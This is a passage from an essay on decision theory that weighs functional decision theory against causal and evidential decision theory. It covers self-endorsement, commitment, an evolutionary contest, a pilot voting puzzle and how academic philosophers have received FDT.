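Not everyone can acquire the disposition that global CDT recommends. A clear-headed person who believes that only two-boxing is rational will probably expect to take both boxes, and a good predictor will see this. To become disposed to one-box, she would need a contract, a drug or some gift for self-deception. Believing CDT can therefore leave people worse off in a world full of predictors, but CDT may still be true.

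### Should a theory recommend itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT in cases where her choice is predicted after the rewrite. Burgess and Joyce accept that this kind of inconsistency over time can be rational.

Suppose one predictor examines an agent on Monday, the agent rewrites herself on Tuesday, and a second predictor examines her on Wednesday. On Friday she faces a pair of boxes from each predictor. She takes both of the first predictor's boxes, expecting $11,000, and only one of the second's, expecting $990,000. The two problems differ only in the date of the forecast.

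Burgess and Joyce can reply that the date matters, because on Tuesday she could still affect what the second predictor would find, while the first had already finished. It isn't inconsistent to run for a bus that is still at the stop and not for one that has left. This defence seems reasonable, though they must still accept that the agent knows, while rewriting herself, that her new self will do things that are irrational by her old theory.

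The demand for self-endorsement also proves less than it seems to. Even a foolish theory can meet it, since an agent who picks whichever option comes first alphabetically will always "keep" her theory rather than "replace" it. A good theory can also fail it in an unusual environment. In one of Adelstein's examples, a government tortures everyone who follows FDT. An FDT agent would then be wise to take a pill that turned her into something else, but nobody would conclude from this that FDT was false.

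Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. A causal decision theorist can then treat Newcomb's predictor as Yudkowsky and Soares treat that government, as someone who makes it profitable to stop being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the predictor rewards an act, while the government punishes a theory. So the argument from self-endorsement depends on the distinction between fair and unfair problems and does not support that distinction.

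### Other ways to the same verdicts

An agent can get many of FDT's gains without accepting the theory. The table compares three alternatives in cases where each agent otherwise cares only about her own payoff.

| | Twin dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Two full boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, bound before the forecast | Defects | One box | One box | Smokes |
| CDT, caring equally about her twin | Cooperates | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smokes |
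| Updateless EDT | Cooperates | One box | One box | Refrains |
| FDT | Cooperates | One box | One box | Smokes |

A CDT agent who binds herself does as well as an FDT agent against anyone who examines her afterwards. She doesn't have to foresee each problem if she can resolve once to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. But a resolution made after she was copied has no effect on what her twin does. She would have to make it before then, so that the twin inherited it.

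Schwarz's alternative, as in the twin case, is a CDT agent who cares about others. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for a fuller account of why evolution might have produced such agents. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

One reader objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them, and so gives up any standard for evaluating decision theories. He compared thought experiments to unit tests, which programmers use to check small parts of their code, and claimed that only FDT passes all of them. Schwarz replied that somebody first has to decide what counts as passing. He thinks FDT fails every test in his essay.

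Another reader raised a harder case for him, about three identical autopilots whose commands go to a majority vote. In Schwarz's version, three human pilots fly a plane by majority vote, and they all know that they reason from the same data. Normally they should carry on to their destination, but if one of them has malfunctioned, it is safer to divert to the nearest airport.

Each pilot can reason that her vote matters only if the other two disagree, and that if they do, something has probably gone wrong, so she should vote to divert. If all three reason like this, they divert on every flight. EDT recommends that they carry on, and so does FDT if their votes depend on the same procedure. Schwarz found it perplexing that CDT apparently recommends diverting, and remarked that this seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up.

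His own remedy doesn't work here. The pilots already want the same thing, so caring more about one another wouldn't change how they vote. They could agree on a rule before take-off, but each would have the same reason to break it in the air unless something bound her to it. This case may be the best evidence that FDT has an advantage outside imagined cases about predictors, although EDT has the same advantage.

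Among philosophers' proposals, Christopher Meacham's comes closest to FDT. In "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010), he suggested that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. The rule applies to the traveller and the transparent boxes even if she never had a chance to bind herself. But it doesn't specify how her binding would be connected to what others do, so a causal and an evidential decision theorist could both adopt it and still disagree about the twins. FDT uses subjunctive dependence to specify the connection, which brings in all the difficulties about mathematical falsehoods.

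Wolfgang Spohn's "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He holds that when you deliberate in front of the boxes, you are finding out what you had already decided. That earlier decision can cause the prediction, so CDT itself recommends one-boxing. The argument requires a causal route from the agent's earlier state to the prediction, but not logical dependence. It also gives the agent no reason to disregard a million dollars that she can already see.

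Updateless EDT picks whatever would have been the best news before the agent observed anything. It agrees with FDT about Parfit's hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and blackmail, and the agent doesn't have to consider what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different value. Its drawback is that it can favour an action that is merely a sign of a good outcome. If a gene makes people more likely to take one box, and a predictor fills the boxes by looking for the gene, an updateless EDT agent takes one box and an FDT agent takes both.

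Adelstein argues that EDT agents, perhaps updateless ones, often do better on average than FDT agents. In his example, the smoking lesion, EDT agents are less likely to smoke, so he expects them to have better health on average. This is true only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT. If half of each group has the lesion, then with the earlier numbers half of each group avoids cancer, so refraining doesn't make the EDT agents any healthier, and they average $500,000 while the FDT agents average $501,000.

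### A contest between theories

Another way to compare the theories' results is to have their followers compete directly in an evolutionary environment. Topper (2020) does this with FDT agents and followers of other theories, and also reports that FDT performs well in several classical games.

The outcome of any such contest depends heavily on what the agents know about one another. Suppose a share x of a population follows FDT, the rest follow CDT, and members are paired at random to play the twins' game. If FDT agents can recognise each other, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. However rare they are, they then do better than CDT agents, with an average payoff of x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 against $1,000.

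If nobody can recognise anyone, an FDT agent has to treat all partners alike. Cooperating is worth x × $1,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates when x is above 0.1%. The averages are then

FDT agents: x × $1,000,000

CDT agents: x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT agents earn $1,000 more whatever x is. If higher earnings mean more offspring, CDT agents will spread until only about one agent in a thousand follows FDT. Almost everyone will then earn little more than $1,000, when everyone could have earned $1,000,000.

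An FDT agent makes no mistake here by her own standard. If she defected, the other FDT agents would too, and each would get only $1,000, so she can't get a CDT agent's payoff by acting like one. But this also means that a population of FDT agents can end up richer than a population of CDT agents even if FDT agents don't end up richer than CDT agents in the same population.

### What academic philosophers think

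Adelstein knows of no academic decision theorist who adopts FDT. He originally counted one, Ben Levinstein, but corrected this after learning that Levinstein doesn't accept the theory. Levinstein did help develop it. He and Soares wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in a leading journal, which presents FDT as a solution to counterexamples that trouble both CDT and EDT.

Adelstein treats it as evidence against FDT that many beginners find something like it attractive, while nearly all the experts who consider it at length reject it. One reader replied that this argument leaves out philosophers at AI companies and independent research organisations, and claimed that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. The reader gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much this changes the balance of expert opinion.

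Although FDT lacks followers, experts still disagree about what to do. About a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and Meacham and Spohn reached some of FDT's verdicts by their own arguments. Philosophers are most united in rejecting the explanation that Yudkowsky and Soares offer, which is not surprising, since they leave its central operation undefined.

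There are also social reasons for the theory's poor reception. Schwarz complains that its supporters usually defend it with "hubris", and says that academic philosophers expect both sides to engage with each other's arguments. He also thinks the paper should have discussed earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and by Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement*. MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly to help the two communities understand their disagreement, and asked the theory's developers to take his criticism as a sign of respect. Some sympathisers think MIRI should have presented the work as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, instead of announcing a clear advance.

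### Commitment under another name

A recent proposal would keep FDT's advice but drop the claim that following it is rational. Everyone agrees that it can be good to bind yourself in advance, so on this proposal you should make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover how to make your future self act irrationally when that is beneficial. A committed agent facing the bomb could then admit that taking Left is a terrible choice and still take it out of loyalty to her past self.

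This proposal explains well why the two sides talk past each other. It also makes FDT's strangest advice easier to imagine following, since people do sometimes keep earlier resolutions even when doing so harms them greatly. But its supporters are too quick to call the general commitment good by definition. An agent has causal reasons to commit herself only to acts that could still help her. If Omega's coin has already landed tails, an earlier commitment to pay would have been good, but committing now would only cost her $100. To extend her commitment to such cases, she needs the updateless standpoint that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

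She also has to keep the commitment when the time comes. If she can't break it, keeping it tests her rationality no more than staying on a couch tests the rationality of someone strapped to it. If she can, she will ask why she should follow a plan that is about to kill her, and causal and functional decision theorists will give her the same two answers as before. The proposal also leaves open how her choices are connected to those of similar but not identical agents, which its supporters treat as a separate problem.

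### Verdicts and reasons

Both sides argue largely from verdicts about cases. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the verdict that the traveller should surely get out of the desert, and MacAskill starts from the verdict that the agent should surely not burn. One critic of this method thinks both sides misuse these verdicts. If you judge that you should cooperate with your twin, the critic argues, you are judging that you have decisive reasons to cooperate, so the judgment can't be a further reason to do so, however strongly you feel it. It should be used to help you discover those reasons, which you can then assess separately.

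The reason to smoke in the smoking lesion case seems to be that a choice shouldn't aim merely at producing good news. The reason to cooperate with your twin seems to be that your twin is logically guaranteed to do what you do, but cooperating for that reason also looks like choosing for the sake of good news. FDT removes this tension by treating you as the algorithm that both twins run, so that your choice settles what both of them do. The critic asks whether there is any reason to think of yourself as an algorithm, other than that it gives the answer you wanted. If not, perhaps you should accept that good news matters after all and give up the intuition about smoking.

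The same criticism applies to arguments from results. To say that one theory performs better, we need to know what counts as performing well under uncertainty, which is much of what the theories disagree about.

The critic may underrate verdicts about particular cases. People often recognise that an argument has gone wrong before they can say where, and a strong reaction to Bomb could reflect a reason that nobody has yet put into words. The critic replies that we have no record of such hunches proving reliable in decision theory. That is fair, but it also counts against hunches about principles. "Choose what has the best effects from here" and "choose as your accurate predictors would have wanted to find you choosing" both sound sensible in the abstract, but each seems wrong in some cases.
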